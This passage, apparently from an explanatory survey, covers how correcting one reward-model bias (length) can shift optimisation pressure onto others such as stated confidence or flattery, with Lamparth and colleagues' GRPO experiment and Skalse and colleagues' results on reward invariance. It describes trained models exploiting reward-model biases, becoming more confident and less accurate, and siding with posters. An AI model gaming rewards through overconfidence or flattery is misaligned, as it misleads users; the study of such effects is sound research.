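The proof uses responses with three measurable features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. People care only about quality, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. The developers correct the score by removing length, which leaves confidence plus quality. The three features are unrelated in the audit sample.

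The same two reward models are then used to train four different reference policies. In each of these, the features follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, but they are correlated in different ways. For a score that is a weighted sum of the features, the best policy under the drift penalty has average features

Σc / β

where c is the list of weights and Σ is the table of correlations in the reference policy. Removing length changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). Average confidence therefore changes by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality by −1/β times the correlation between length and quality. With β = 1, and 0.1 as the small positive correlation that the proof leaves open, the four cases are as follows.

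| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same results in all four cases, because the audit sample, the two reward models and the true worth don't change. But the correction improves the trained policy in two cases and harms it in the other two. If a policy's longer answers tend to be better, the old bonus for length was raising quality by accident, and removing it makes the policy worse.

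The labels are slightly odd because confidence falls in both rows where it changes. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another bias as redirection, in either direction. If the length–confidence correlation had the opposite sign, confidence would rise instead, which is closer to what "substitution" suggests, and the audit would look the same.

The paper also gives the best way around its own theorem. The proof needs an audit sample that differs from what the reference policy writes. If the sample comes from that policy and β is known, an auditor can weight each response by e^(score/β) to estimate, without any training, what the trained policy will do. This works when training changes the policy only moderately. It fails for responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives, such as the odd one above, because nine audits out of ten would contain no example to weight.

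Otherwise the auditor has to look at trained policies. A companion theorem states that the auditor can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other biases on the policies' own responses, before and after the correction. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but it makes a useful checklist. It covers only the biases the auditor has listed.

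### Curbing one bias and getting another

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a Llama chatbot with 3 billion parameters on the scores of a Skywork reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of length. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
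|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and much less accurate. Training runs without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so ordinary reinforcement learning didn't cause this. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the chatbot probably hadn't lost the knowledge.

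The experiment shows convincingly that an apparently successful correction can do harm. The evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Overcorrecting for length might explain both changes, since a heavy penalty could make the chatbot drop its hedges along with useful content.

Lamparth and colleagues also studied how length relates to flattery by analyzing 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, penalizing length didn't significantly change flattery, although this correlation suggested it might increase it. When two biases are correlated, a model may replace one with the other, but it won't always do so.

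They then tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One correction estimates how scores depend on length across a whole pool of responses and subtracts that trend. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer reward models all ended up favoring shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

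The other correction, which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had themselves proposed, removed a direction from the representation. It improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured the trained policy and found an improvement, but they didn't track a stated list of other biases. These corrections may well work, but we can't tell from the published evidence whether they also strengthened another bias.

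### Different ties, same behavior

Some ties make no difference to what a policy learns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the best behavior unchanged in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They consider agents that act in a series of steps and receive a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Each step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1.

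Several kinds of change leave the optimal policies as they were:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. The function Φ can give any number to each state, except that it is zero for end states.
- Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average.

The most general kind, an optimality-preserving transformation, includes all of these. It can change the rewards in any way that leaves the same actions best in every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that no amount of observed optimal behavior can narrow down the reward any further than this.

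For an example of potential shaping, take an agent that can reach the exit through room A or room B. Entering either room earns 0, leaving A earns 10 and leaving B earns 5. With γ = 0.9, the route through A is worth 9 in total and the route through B is worth 4.5. Now let Φ be 10 for room B and 0 everywhere else. The rewards on the route through B become

entering B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

leaving B: 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −5

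The total is 9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5, as before, so A is still the better route. But an auditor who compares only the first steps would find the rooms tied under the original reward and the worse room ahead by 9 points under the new one.

Audits of process reward models could go wrong in this way if training sums the step scores. The argument doesn't apply when the reward is the lowest step score, as it is for the Qwen model in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments. A reward model that scores a whole response at once treats it as a single step, so potential shaping adds the same constant to every score for a prompt and preserves ties.

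Some ties between whole responses still don't affect which response is best. If the best response scores 3 and two others score 1, changing those two scores to 2 and −5 breaks their tie, but a policy that always gives the best response won't change. This is less reassuring in practice because real training rarely produces such a policy. For two standard models of agents that choose better actions more often but not always, Skalse and colleagues prove that only potential shaping and redistribution leave behavior unchanged, so even scaling the rewards can change it.

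The same is true of training with a drift penalty. In the earlier example with right, convincing and clumsy answers, the trained policy gave convincing wrong answers 70 per cent of the time. Doubling all the scores preserves the exact ties and the ranking, but raises that share to 79 per cent.

They also prove that comparisons between complete courses of action contain enough information to find the best behavior. The theorem assumes unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, though Xing questions the assumption about raters. It also holds only while the environment stays the same.

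Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each with a true reward of 1, and a safe alternative earns 0.8. A learned reward of 2 for one outcome and 0 for the other has the same average, so it leads to the same choice. If the agent then moves to a place where the outcome with the learned reward of 0 occurs 90 per cent of the time, the action is still truly worth 1, but its average learned reward falls to 0.2, so the agent chooses the worse, safe alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fitted perfectly in the old environment can imply any value for that action in the new one. This problem arises only when rewards depend on what happens after an action, so it matters more for agents that act in the world than for a chatbot that receives a single score for each answer.
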